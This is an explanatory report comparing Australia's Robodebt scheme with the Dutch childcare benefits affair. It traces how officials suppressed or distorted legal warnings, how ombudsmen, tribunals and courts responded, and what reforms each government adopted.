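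In March 2015, the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending, in a paper that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the paper.

#### What the Ombudsman was told

After a surge of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and asked for the relevant documents, including legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first response. The second response included it, along with a new legal opinion. It also claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme since 2014 to deal with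 the department's concerns, an explanation Wilson knew was misleading.

The new opinion approved averaging as a "last resort" without citing any statute or case, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a royal commission into the scheme, found that the opinion was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The Ombudsman's questions had led the department to produce worse legal advice than it already had.

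The Ombudsman's office also dropped the matter too easily. Louise Macleod, a senior official there, had concerns about averaging but could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include them in the final report, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. The office also removed questions about legality that had appeared in the draft. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported Glenn's later testimony that he had doubted the department's legal advice and that it would have been right to refer the department to a tribunal. Holmes found that the published report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Human Services, which had paused the scheme to make improvements, resumed it.

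#### Losses nobody appealed

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017, one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in five cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher division, which published its decisions, but instead it cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and continued averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish first-level rulings on social security, other recipients had no way to learn that the department kept losing on this point.

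Social Services used a similar tactic with its lawyers. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not allow averaging, and the department never asked for a final version. An official could then say that the department had received no final advice against the scheme.

AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) notes that the courts could end Robodebt but had to wait for someone to sue. When a recipient brought a case in early 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero, which left little to dispute. A second recipient sued, and in September the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded the case in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

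### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance toward childcare costs. From 2013, its benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones without knowing why they had scored high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

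The model only helped choose whom to check. The harm came largely from the office's later decisions, which treated the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove payment of a €200 contribution might have to repay the whole €10,000. Many of the worst cases began with a team that investigated childminding agencies for fraud, rather than with the model. Politicians had demanded tougher action in 2013 after news reports that Bulgarian gangs were abusing Dutch benefits.

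In one case, the office stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser, reviewed the case in March 2017 and concluded in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and members of parliament did not see the memo until late 2020.

The National Ombudsman, an outside body, reached much the same conclusion without it. Its critical report on the same families, *No Power Play but Fair Play* (August 2017), recommended compensation. But the Ombudsman cannot order an agency to pay, and the families had to wait until an advisory committee backed compensation in 2019.

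Parents who went to court did little better. The office gave judges incomplete files, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed with the office that the law required full repayment. It abandoned that interpretation only in October 2019. Its administrative division later acknowledged that it had kept the strict interpretation for too long.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists obtained internal documents. A parliamentary committee then questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), found that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and also blamed parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

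### What each country changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made recommendations aimed at each point where information had stopped:

- Budget proposals should include any legal advice on whether the law has to change first.
- Departments should finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level social security decisions that raise important legal questions.
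- Agency heads and staff should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.
- The government should consider creating or expanding a body to audit automated decisions.

The Australian Government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill to create the duty to assist and give the Ombudsman wider powers. By March 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These did not include the audit body for automated decisions, which would have been the most useful of the reforms for finding the next faulty system. Holmes had asked the government only to consider creating it.

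The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because the law does not allow prosecutors to use key admissions made during its investigation.

The Netherlands softened the all-or-nothing rule and put more effort into finding and auditing algorithms. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and a unit at the Data Protection Authority began coordinating their supervision the next month. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the ministries, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it counted 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. Agencies had not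 assessed the risks of more than half.

The same kind of mistake happened again. In 2024, the Dutch education minister apologized because a system for choosing which students to check for grant fraud had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Many parents in the childcare affair are still waiting for compensation, which the government said in 2025 it aims to finish paying by the end of 2027.

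### Did the warnings reach anyone who could act?

In both countries, government lawyers identified the problem early, but their warnings did not reach an outside body in time. In Australia, the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice with a false explanation attached, and could have published its doubts but did not. The tribunal reached the right answer on its own, but it could correct only one person's debt at a time. In the Netherlands, Palmen's memo stayed inside the tax administration for more than three years. Lighter procedures would not have helped in either case. Australian officials had already skipped the consultation that Collins wanted, and had moved from draft proposal to Cabinet approval in a few months.

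An earlier lawsuit might have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands. Robodebt's legal basis was so weak that the government conceded once a case seemed likely to reach judgment, so a published ruling in 2017 might have ended the scheme two years sooner. The Dutch parents did get rulings, but they lost because the highest court agreed with the tax administration's reading of the law. They needed someone who could question that reading, and parliament could have changed the law at any time.

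Australia's new duty to assist should make it harder to mislead an Ombudsman who is already investigating. It would not have revealed the 2014 advice in 2015, when the Ombudsman had not yet opened an inquiry and did not know to ask for it. The Dutch register has a similar gap, because the public can learn from it that a system exists but not that the agency's own lawyer has objected to it. Either country could fix this by requiring agencies to send the Ombudsman any written legal advice that a system already in use is probably unlawful. Some officials would respond by asking their lawyers not to put such advice in writing, so the rule would also have to protect lawyers who refuse.
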